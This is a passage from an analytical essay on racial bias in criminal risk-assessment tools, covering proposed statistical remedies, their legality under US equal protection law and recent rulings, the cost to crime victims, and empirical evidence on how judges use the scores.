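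Even violent crime may be too broad an outcome. Based on arrest rates in the 16 states, a White man who commits an aggravated assault is more than twice as likely to be arrested as one who commits a rape. A tool that forecasts any violent arrest will therefore tend to underestimate the risk posed by people whose likely next offence is rape. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* recommends either correcting for this or forecasting the particular crime of concern, as some tools already do for violence between partners. However, a narrower outcome leaves fewer cases for training a model.

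## Whether US law permits the remedies

If a city discounts only Black defendants' prior arrests, two people with identical records get different scores because of their race, which the city would struggle to justify under current constitutional law. Ignoring everyone's loitering arrests would carry much less legal risk. No court appears to have ruled on any of the four remedies, so lawyers have to infer their legality from cases about schools, prisons, sentencing and voting.

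### The equal protection rules

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restricts how state and local governments may distinguish between people. As Slobogin explains, most distinctions need only a rational basis, which can be common sense without any data. A government that classifies people by race must instead pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a use of race narrowly tailored to it. Classifying people by sex requires a justification almost as strong.

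Courts are much more tolerant of rules that don't mention race, even if the rules affect racial groups very differently. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution. A challenger must also prove a discriminatory purpose. Meyn (2021) notes in *Race-Based Remedies in Criminal Law* that *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) leads to the same result in criminal cases.

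A Black defendant is therefore unlikely to win a challenge to an ordinary risk tool by showing that the tool has a higher false positive rate for Black people. Developers seldom intend that disparity and probably want to avoid it. Some lawyers argue that an agency shows intent by continuing to use a tool whose racial effects it knows about, but this is not established law. *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms*, which applies the intent requirement to biased risk tools, acknowledges the requirement's sharp critics.

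These rules reflect a disagreement about what equal protection is for. On the anticlassification view, government should not sort people by race, whichever race benefits. On the antisubordination view, government should not keep down a group it has historically oppressed, and it may take account of race to repair the damage. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal school segregation, fits both views. Where the two conflict, the Supreme Court has usually chosen anticlassification. The law therefore does not require a city to make its risk scores more equal, and it limits how a city may do so.

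### Where race enters each remedy

| Remedy | Where the developers use race | Same record, same score? | Likely legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out discretionary arrests | Nowhere | Yes | Rational basis, unless the purpose is discriminatory |
| Down-weighting re-arrests equally for everyone | Nowhere | Yes | Rational basis, unless the purpose is discriminatory |
| White-training | Choosing the training cases | Yes | Unsettled |
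| Discounting Black defendants' priors | Scoring each defendant | No | Strict scrutiny |
| Optimal transport | Training the model and scoring each defendant | No | Strict scrutiny |

Some variants fall under a different test. Discounting everyone's drug arrests is a neutral rule, so it faces the same test as the first two remedies. Giving Black people's re-arrests less weight than White people's uses race in training. Berk and Elzarka applied their down-weighting to a White-trained model, so their version also has whatever legal problem white-training has.

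White-training is the hardest case. Once the model is trained, changing a defendant's race would not change the score. Slobogin quotes the law professor Aziz Huq, who suggests that including race in training data may be acceptable, since "an official's mere awareness of race raises no constitutional problem." But developers who exclude every Black person's case go well beyond awareness. Yang and Dobbie's method of neutralizing race is probably somewhat easier to defend, because it excludes nobody from the training data.

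Defendants of either race could object to white-training because it can raise scores in both groups, as in the New Orleans example. A Black defendant might also argue, as Ewert did in Canada, that nobody had shown the tool to be valid for people like him. The same problem arose in a 2007 Minnesota case, where experts declined to score a woman on a tool for sexual reoffending because nobody had validated it on women. Berk and Elzarka could at least answer that they had tested their model on Black defendants.

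Discounting and transport also require someone to assign each defendant to a race before the tool can produce a score. A person with one Black and one White parent might be rated high risk under one label and low risk under the other. The Supreme Court criticized two universities' racial categories as imprecise when it struck down their admissions programmes in 2023. That criticism would be harder to answer if the category could determine whether someone goes to jail.

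### Neutral rules adopted for racial reasons

Berk and Elzarka proposed all four remedies in response to complaints about race. A challenger could therefore argue that even a neutral remedy has a racial purpose.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* gives that argument some support. After a federal judge held that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated the Voting Rights Act because it lacked an additional majority-Black district, the state drew a new map that included one. The Court struck down the new map on April 29, 2026, with three justices dissenting. The majority applied strict scrutiny because the state's "underlying goal was racial", and said that letting race play any part in government decisions departs from the rule that applies in almost every other context.

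The comparison with a risk tool is imperfect. Louisiana drew a district so that more than half of its voting-age population would be Black. A city that stops counting loitering arrests in its risk tool does not sort anyone by race, and White defendants with such arrests benefit too. The city can also give a non-racial reason for the change, since a loitering arrest may depend more on where police patrol than on how dangerous the person is.

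Down-weighting would be more open to legal challenge if developers kept lowering the weight until Black and White defendants received forecasts of violence in some chosen proportion. The weight would be the same for everyone, but the developers would have picked it to hit a racial target. A city would be less open to challenge if it chose its predictors and weights based on accuracy or the harm errors cause, and kept records showing that it had.

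### Correcting an error or changing a true score

Slobogin defends what he calls race-conscious calibration, which in effect uses a different algorithm for each race. A Black man in New Orleans with three arrests could then fall into a much lower risk category than a White man with three arrests. This classifies people by race, but he argues that it should not count as an equal protection violation.

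His argument depends on why the score changes. If a tool correctly puts a man's risk at 60% and officials lower it to 50% so that two groups' false positive rates match, they replace a true estimate with a false one. Now suppose the man's true risk is 50%, and the tool gives 60% only because police arrested him for things they would have ignored in a White man. Lowering the score to 50% then removes an error the government caused. No legitimate state interest can justify keeping that error, and correcting it avoids needless detention without hiding real danger.

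The distinction is persuasive in principle, but a court would have to tell the two cases apart, and the number of arrests is the same in both. Even a city that knows how unequal its policing is would find it hard to estimate the right discount, and if it chose too large a discount, it would be making the kind of change that Slobogin rejects.

### Meyn's racial disparity cap

Meyn, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, goes further than Slobogin. Under Meyn's proposed "racial disparity cap", a county would calculate each racial group's average risk score and subtract any excess over the White average from the score of everyone in that group. Despite its name, the cap would remove the whole average gap instead of limiting it.

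In Meyn's example, the average scores are 5 for White, 6 for Latino and 7 for Black defendants. The last two rows of the table assume that a score of 6 or more counts as high risk.

| | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Amount subtracted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Adjusted score for a raw score of 7.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| High risk after adjustment? | Yes | Yes | No |
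| Equivalent cut-off on the raw score | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The cap resembles optimal transport applied to scores, but it matches only the groups' averages, not the full range of scores. It doesn't require the tool's formula, so a county could apply it to a commercial product whose workings are secret. The adjustment would also vary by place. Meyn cites figures showing that police were 3.2 times as likely to arrest Black residents as White residents for possessing marijuana in Milwaukee County and 34.9 times as likely in neighbouring Ozaukee County, and would expect a larger adjustment in Ozaukee.

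The proposal assumes that discrimination explains every significant gap in scores, including gaps that arise through poverty. Meyn cites a study of Philadelphia that found violence is now most common in the areas that a 1937 map marked as unworthy of investment because of who lived there. In Meyn's view, a risk score should leave out danger that comes from such a history. Slobogin's argument does not support leaving it out, because people whom injustice has made more likely to commit violence are still more likely to commit it. If policing caused one point of the two-point gap and real differences in offending caused the other, his reasoning would support subtracting one point, but the cap subtracts two.

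Mayson objects that unless we know how often people really offend, adjusting scores to get a preferred pattern "merely distorts the predictive mirror". Meyn replies that the unadjusted score is already distorted, since it measures the chance of being caught under discriminatory policing. This is a good reason to distrust the unadjusted score, but it doesn't show that the right correction equals the whole gap.

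Huq, Mayson and Deborah Hellman, another law professor, doubted that courts would accept adjustments of this kind. Meyn is more hopeful because courts have deferred to police and prison officials more than to universities. In *Wittmer v. Peters* (1996), a federal appeals court let a prison prefer a Black candidate for a supervisor's job because of how inmates would perceive the staff. The court relied on expert opinion, without empirical evidence, even though the prison had not first tried a race-neutral solution. A county could similarly argue that it needs the cap because residents who think the courts are racist will not cooperate with them, which makes everyone less safe.

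Under Meyn's proposal, the county would show narrow tailoring by pointing to neutral measures it had already tried, fitting the remedy to the need and the harm, avoiding an undue burden on any group, and reviewing the policy regularly. The cap suits regular review because the county would recalculate the averages, and the adjustment would shrink if the gap narrowed.

A White defendant would probably sue, arguing that the same two-point reduction would have got him released. Meyn sees a weakness in that claim. Allan Bakke, a White applicant who challenged a medical school's racial quota in the 1970s, could argue that he would have had a better chance of a place without the quota, but abolishing the cap would not change the White defendant's score. The defendant could still argue that the county had denied him a benefit because of his race, which may be enough to bring a case.

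### *Buck v. Davis* and the 2023 admissions ruling

In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a death penalty case, the Supreme Court wrote that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant's race makes him a future danger. Slobogin points out that the Court did not discuss whether a state interest might justify such an argument. Before *Buck*, one could argue that a tool may use race if race adds enough accuracy, because protecting the public is a compelling interest.

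Supporters of race-conscious correction can reply that they would use race to lower Black defendants' scores, not to raise them. Berk and Elzarka at least intended their discount to do this, but not every method that gives a tool access to race would. In Berk and Elzarka's city, a model fitted separately to Black defendants might well raise some of their scores, and those defendants would have a strong claim under *Buck*. A city could avoid that claim by using race only when it lowered Black defendants' scores, but it would then have a harder time arguing that it was simply pursuing accuracy.

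The larger obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, which came two years after Slobogin and Meyn published their arguments. The Court rejected the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It wrote that, outside university admissions, its precedents had identified only two interests that could justify race-based government action: remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that broke the law, and avoiding imminent and serious risks to safety in prisons, such as a race riot. *American Constitutionalism* reproduces the passage. In *Callais*, the Court repeated this "very short list" and added compliance with the Voting Rights Act, narrowly interpreted.

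This makes Meyn's argument from public confidence hard to sustain. *Wittmer* concerned staff inside a prison, and a pretrial hearing does not usually involve an imminent threat to prison safety. Meyn also relied on *Grutter* and *Fisher*, which had allowed universities to consider race in admissions, but the 2023 ruling largely ended that practice. Assuming that discrimination in society at large explains the gap further weakens the argument, because the Court had called such discrimination "too amorphous" a basis for a racial remedy as early as 1986.

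Slobogin's argument has a better chance because he wants to undo the effects of particular government wrongdoing. Suppose a court found that a city's police had illegally targeted Black residents for drug arrests between 2010 and 2015. The city could propose discounting Black defendants' drug arrests from those years. That would at least resemble a remedy for identified discrimination, though a judge might ask why the city did not discount everyone's drug arrests from that period or review the suspect arrests one by one.

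Berk and Elzarka's discount would be much harder to defend. They took no position on whether the claims of bias were true, but a city relying on the remedial interest would have to prove past discrimination. They also had no theory linking the square root of a person's priors to the effects of policing. The universities lost partly because their aims were not measurable enough and they could not show a meaningful connection between their methods and those aims. Their programmes also had no logical end point and used race as a stereotype or a negative. A discount that treats every Black defendant's record as inflated, even if the defendant has just moved from a lightly policed town, could be challenged as stereotyping.

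### Separate tracks and separate cut-offs

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether all uses of race in scoring are equally objectionable. A tool might apply one formula to everyone but set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, or it might use separate tracks, with each race having its own predictors or weights. Hellman accepts that separate cut-offs are disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a trait such as race, but she argues that separate tracks are not.

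Hellman bases her argument on comparisons with the census and with police searches for suspects. The census records people's race, and the results affect how officials draw districts and spend money, but courts do not apply strict scrutiny to it. She thinks this is because the effects on any individual are too remote. Police may look for a suspect of a particular race if a witness described one. In doing so, they rely on a generalization about how reliable witnesses are, not about how members of that race behave. Hellman argues that tracks are similar in both respects, because race only determines which other facts the tool considers, and the generalization concerns what a fact such as unstable housing indicates about a person of a given race.

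The philosophers Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis reject both comparisons in *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* In their example of two men with the same drug convictions, only the White man counts as high risk, and his race is the sole reason. No single answer on a census form affects an identifiable person so directly. A developer could also score everyone by one formula and adjust for race at the end, with the same results, and it would be odd if the order of the steps changed whether the practice was wrong.

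Purves and Davis also think that tracks depend on racial generalizations. Using "unstable housing predicts re-arrest among White people" to score a particular White man requires assuming that White people with unstable housing have a certain probability of re-arrest, which is a claim about members of a race. They seem right about this, since the tool forecasts what the defendant will do, while police who use a witness's description are trying to find out who did something.

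Purves and Davis see a moral difference between separate cut-offs and separate tracks. If the cut-off is 6 for White defendants and 8 for Black defendants, every White defendant has reason to prefer the other group's cut-off, whatever his record. With separate tracks, some White defendants would do better on the Black track and some would do worse. Tracks can also make forecasts more accurate for both groups, which might lower both groups' false positive rates. Purves and Davis suggest this could help tracks survive strict scrutiny.

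That does not settle whether separate cut-offs are wrong. Raising the cut-off only for Black defendants leaves White defendants no worse off, as long as courts do not limit how many people they release. It may also help repair past injustice. But people who would not reoffend would face different risks of being wrongly labelled high-risk solely because of their race, which seems to violate equality before the law. Purves and Davis leave the question open.

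The legal question is probably more settled. Meyn's cap is arithmetically the same as setting separate cut-offs by race, which is disparate treatment. If Purves and Davis are right about tracks, Slobogin's race-specific algorithms are disparate treatment too, and both remedies would face strict scrutiny.

### Courts and federal policy in 2026

Courts have accepted risk scores as one factor in sentencing, as the Indiana Supreme Court did in 2010 and the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). They have rarely had to consider racial adjustments because, as Slobogin reported in 2021, no mainstream tool used race.

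*Loomis* is the closest decision, but it concerned sex. Eric Loomis argued that a sentence based partly on COMPAS violated due process, in part because the tool considered his sex. The court disagreed, reasoning that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women. A city could make the same argument about race if the same record indicates a different risk of reoffending for different groups. But racial classifications face a stricter test than those based on sex, and the court did not explicitly decide the equal protection question even for sex.

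State law can also block a remedy. Ohio forbids courts to base a felony sentence on race, and Tennessee's sentencing law excludes considerations of race. A racial discount at sentencing would be hard to reconcile with either statute, even if federal courts allowed it.

Courts have not halted every race-based remedy since 2023. In February 2026, a federal judge in Washington State declined to suspend a programme that helps first-time homebuyers from certain racial groups, according to Orrick's *Court declines to halt Washington's racial equity homeownership program* (2026). Applicants must show that they or their ancestors lived in the state before April 1968, so eligibility does not depend on race alone. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern criminal justice, so a city can take only limited encouragement from it.

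Federal agencies have stopped treating unequal effects as a violation in themselves. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which can include police departments and courts. For decades, Justice Department regulations also barred these programmes from using methods with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate liability for such effects, known as disparate-impact liability, as far as possible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed it from the Department's rules on December 10, 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change to its rules in June, and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate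 impact rule* (2026).

The practical effect on risk tools is probably modest. Private individuals could not sue under the disparate-impact regulations after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and the U.S. Department of Justice describes its enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews between the 2020 and 2024 financial years, while it made about 21,600 awards over four years. Still, a city whose tool flags far more Black than White defendants now has less reason to fear losing federal money over it.

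The Department also deleted a provision that allowed, and sometimes required, recipients to take affirmative action to overcome the effects of discrimination, so a city can no longer cite it to defend a racial discount. The Department still accepts that the Constitution permits narrowly tailored action, in limited circumstances, to remedy a government's own identified discrimination.

Cities may measure how their tools affect each group, and statistics on unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that guidance from the Attorney General in July 2025 recommended that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, which is in tension with the new rule. A city that finds a large gap in its scores can respond most safely by making the same change for everyone, whether to the predictors, the offences that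 count or the outcome.

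## The cost to victims and the aim of political acceptability

A city that gives everyone's violent re-arrests less weight is probably acting legally, but its tool may miss people who go on to hurt someone. Berk and Elzarka raise this problem in the last paragraph of their paper, warning that any method that discounts prior arrests or re-arrests also discounts the harm to the victims of those crimes, who often live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The city they studied had 351 homicides in 2018, and 92% of the victims were African-American. They ask whether it is fair to discount these deaths.

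### Which discounts put victims at risk

The homicide figures show who suffers most from violence in the city, but not how much of it a risk tool could prevent. Berk and Elzarka do not report how many of the killers a magistrate had recently released. Their own data give a better idea of the scale. If Black defendants had been re-arrested for violence at the White rate of 7%, instead of 11%, there would have been about 8,000 fewer violent re-arrests over eight and a half years. Most violent crime is between people of the same race, so the victims were probably mostly Black.

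The warning fits some of the remedies better than others. A tool uses a prior arrest to predict what a person may do next, not to measure the harm already done. If heavy policing has inflated someone's record, discounting that record can make the forecast more accurate, which protects future victims. A tool that ignores loitering arrests puts hardly anyone at risk, but ignoring a 16-year-old's arrest for a shooting might endanger people.

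Down-weighting violent re-arrests is exactly what the warning describes, because it makes a missed violent crime count for less. But even at the officials' cost ratio of 1 to 1, the pooled model already missed about three quarters of violent re-arrests.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai deny that making a tool fairer must harm the public. They trained a series of models on the COMPAS data and compared the most accurate with one that rated Black people and everyone else low risk at nearly the same rate. The fairer model wrongly rated only 3 people high risk, compared with 90 for the most accurate model, but 421 of the people it rated low risk were arrested again, compared with 231. They do not count this increase as a real harm because they consider re-arrest a biased measure. They also cite research showing that a developer can usually find several equally accurate models, some with smaller racial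 disparities.

Both points are reasonable, but neither removes the harm to victims. The fairer model missed 190 more re-arrests, and some of the people re-arrested probably harmed someone, though it is unclear how many because the figures cover re-arrests of every kind. Mayson cites another analysis of the Broward County data, which estimated that equalizing false positive rates while detaining the same number of people would increase violent crime by 7%. She adds that the extra errors could fall mainly on Black communities. A tool that misses half of all re-arrests in each group misses more in the group with more re-arrests.

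### What a forecast leads to

A missed forecast harms a victim only if a correct one would have changed what the court did. According to *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, algorithms influence decisions about individuals but do not make them. Everyone in Berk and Elzarka's data had been released by a magistrate, including those later re-arrested for violence. If the city used the model only to pick out extra people to detain, even the down-weighted version would reduce the number of victims, at least in the short run. The model would add victims if a reassuring forecast persuaded a magistrate to release someone dangerous whom the court would otherwise have held. The data cannot show how often that would happen.

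Detention also prevents less violence than the forecasts suggest. About one in five of the Black defendants whom the white-trained model forecast as violent had a violent re-arrest, probably within 21 months. If a court held everyone in this group for three months, and the re-arrests would otherwise have been spread evenly over the 21 months, detention would prevent only a seventh of them. The court would have to hold 35 people to prevent one violent re-arrest. Re-arrests may come sooner after release than this assumes, which would make detention more effective.

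Detaining people can itself lead to crime. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, cites research finding that pretrial detention made defendants more likely to plead guilty and did not reduce crime overall, because it made them more likely to offend later. Mayson cites a study that found more new charges among detained people within 18 months of their bail hearings. In the example, if detention made each of the 35 people three percentage points more likely to be re-arrested for a violent offense afterwards, it would cause slightly more violence than it prevented. Detained people may also lose their jobs or be abused in custody, and their families suffer too.

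The harm to victims is a good reason not to give less weight to violent re-arrests casually, but it is not evidence that forecasting violence more often would make the city safer.

### The argument from acceptability

No tool can meet every standard of fairness, and stakeholders disagree about which standards matter most. Berk and Elzarka would therefore have a city show stakeholders the confusion tables for several versions of a tool and adopt one that enough of them can accept. They expect most versions to be eliminated quickly and the remaining ones to be so similar that "there is not much to argue about".

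Their own trials make that doubtful. The share of Black defendants whom the models forecast as violent ranged from 5% with down-weighting to 21% with square roots. If stakeholders rank the tools differently, the choice can depend on the voting procedure, as Berk and Elzarka acknowledge in a footnote on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three tools as follows.

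| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | A | B | C |
| Public defenders | B | C | A |
| Neighbourhood groups | C | A | B |

Two of three groups prefer tool A to tool B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a committee compares two tools at a time and drops the loser, the tool it considers last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the tool.

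Whoever picks the committee has at least as much power. A contributor to The Marshall Project's *Debating Risk Assessment Tools* (2017) wrote that New York City was updating its tool with researchers, prosecutors, defenders, judges, police, advocates "and others". The list does not name defendants or crime victims, who have the most at stake, though they may have been among the others. Opponents of all risk tools are also too numerous to leave out. Mayson reports that more than a hundred civil rights organizations signed a statement against pretrial tools in 2018, and that local campaigners effectively halted a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania law required. A committee that includes such groups may never agree on a tool, but leaving them out would make any agreement less meaningful. Berk and Elzarka leave the choice of participants and rules to others because they consider it beyond their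 expertise.

### Answering a charge that may be false

Berk and Elzarka recommend responding to prominent complaints "even if they are unsupported by the facts". This advice is easy to defend when the change does little harm, as when officials dropped zip codes. Nobody can measure unrecorded crime, so the developers cannot show that their doubts about police bias are correct. A city can therefore remove a doubtful predictor as a precaution, without conceding that its critics are right.

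The defence is weaker when the change makes the forecasts worse. A judge who reads "low risk" will assume this is the tool's best estimate, not a compromise with its critics. Mayson argues that people who want to reject risk assessment should do so openly instead of undermining it through adjustments for equality. She thinks such adjustments could cause deep resentment. The developers could partly answer this objection by telling courts what they changed, why, and how many more violent re-arrests the tool now misses.

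Berk and Elzarka do not treat acceptance as proof of fairness. They write that political acceptability has "no deeper meaning", and they separate it from theories of justice such as John Rawls's and Amartya Sen's. They add that an acceptable reform might do the most total good but distribute it very unequally. This answers the charge that they confuse popularity with justice, but it also means that acceptance has little moral weight unless the people made worse off have understood the tool and agreed to it.

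They also reply that critics should compare the tool with current practice, not with perfection. A coin flip would give every defendant the same chance of release, but it would free many dangerous people and jail many harmless ones. They concede that rejecting all tools would have some merit if critics knew which reforms would secure social justice and could carry them out quickly.

Even an agreement that everyone accepts may not last. Green describes how New Jersey released several defendants facing gun charges and police then rearrested them. The Attorney General's office pressed the courts to change the tool so that it recommended detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017, US immigration authorities changed their tool to recommend detention in every case.

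### Changing the response to risk

Mayson considers three common strategies: removing predictors linked to race, adjusting forecasts to make groups more equal, and abandoning algorithms. She calls them "at best superficial and at worst counterproductive". All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, so any accurate forecast will reproduce past inequality, whether a judge or a computer makes it. If arrest is a poor guide to serious crime, she argues, courts should stop predicting arrest. If the data do reflect serious crime, courts should change how they respond to high-risk scores.

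Mayson would have courts usually respond to high risk with help. A judgment of risk, unlike a judgment of blame, is no reason to punish anyone, so a court should ask what a high-risk defendant needs to stay out of trouble. It could still detain the few people who pose an acute threat. A false alarm would then do much less damage, because it would bring someone unneeded help instead of jail.

Mayson's proposal to respond to risk with help, such as housing or treatment, would change the value of the four remedies. Down-weighting made forecasts of violence much rarer, which helps defendants if such a forecast leads to jail. If it led to help instead, the same change would deny that help to many Black defendants. Mayson accepts that there is very little evidence on which measures reduce an individual's risk, which is the practical weakness of her proposal. She cites an estimate that ten more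 community nonprofits per 100,000 residents reduce the murder rate by 9%, but that estimate concerns whole neighbourhoods, not help for particular defendants.

Green objects to the tools more broadly and judges them by whether they help to reduce, and eventually end, the use of prisons. On that standard he finds three faults:

- Their effects are indeterminate, because officials decide what counts as high risk and judges decide what to do about it. In Cook County, Illinois, judges departed from a pretrial tool 85% of the time and released far fewer people than it recommended.
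- They are individualistic. They look for risky people and ignore the conditions, such as poor housing and health care, that make some groups riskier than others.
- They make the existing system seem legitimate, because jailing people on the basis of a careful forecast looks fair.

Green adds that even a tool that made no mistakes would label more Black people high risk, because past oppression has raised their actual risk. None of the four remedies addresses this, since each changes the forecast but not the response to it.

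The evidence is strongest for the first fault, but a city could reduce it by deciding in advance how a score will be used. Whether the other two count as faults depends more on the standard used to judge the tool. Someone who wants fewer mistaken detentions this year could accept a tool that does nothing to end imprisonment. Green's warning that modest reforms weaken the demand for larger ones is plausible, though hard to test.

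### Judges without a tool

Abandoning the tools would leave judges to predict risk themselves. Mayson thinks this would probably be worse. Judges rely on much the same criminal records, may have biases of their own, and may not know why they consider someone dangerous. Researchers can run an algorithm on thousands of cases, measure its errors by race and change it, but they cannot do that with a judge's private reasoning. This advantage disappears if a company keeps its formula secret.

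The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk, mostly of missing court, nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% while reducing racial disparities. That algorithm was far more advanced than the tools most courts use. They also describe a 2025 study that found that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations produced more false positives than judges' own decisions.

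Slobogin (2023) argues in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that the results of well-validated tools should usually determine pretrial decisions. He expects this to reduce detention substantially without producing racial disparities. Any adjustment to the tool would then matter much more to defendants and victims, because judges would correct fewer of its errors.

### Racial disparities in real decisions

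In *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) reviewed 21 articles on how risk tools affect racial disparities in American courts and prisons. Ten found that a tool did not create or worsen disparities, and eight found that it reduced them or would have done so if officials had followed it. Three found that it led to harsher treatment of one racial group. In one of those three, White people on probation with low scores received longer sentences than Black people with similar scores.

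The review rated the quality of each article.

| | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparities unchanged or reduced (18 articles) | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| One group treated more harshly (3 articles) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both articles that found harm to Black defendants were weak, but the reassuring evidence is limited too. Only two of the five strong articles in the first row compared decisions before and after a court adopted a tool, the design Lawson and colleagues consider best. Seven of the ten articles that found no effect also found that disparities persisted. Most of the tools were short point scales, so the review provides little evidence about a machine-learning model trained only on White defendants.

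Judges can also widen disparities by how they respond to a tool, and equalizing its forecasts would not correct that. Mayson cites research on Kentucky, where judges in rural, mostly White counties responded to the scores differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents. As a result, the new process mainly benefited White defendants. Green cites two experiments in which a high score raised people's estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for White ones. *Judging Risk* finds that decision-makers often fail to use the tools consistently.

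More recent work suggests that risk scores have small effects on judges' decisions. In the first randomized field trial, between 2017 and 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not in others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but across 1,891 cases, receiving it did not significantly change their error rates for either race or either sex. A trial of that size could miss a small effect, especially within one racial group. If the scores change few decisions, adjusting them would endanger few victims and free few defendants.

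The average may hide differences between judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases could alter a trial's estimated effect. In another 2025 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses predicted little.

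Another randomized trial of the same tool took place in Utah, where judges made the first release decision from written files instead of at a hearing. For *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers obtained everything the judges saw, including the police statements supporting each arrest. In most other studies, a judge who overrides a score may have noticed something in court that the researchers don't know about.
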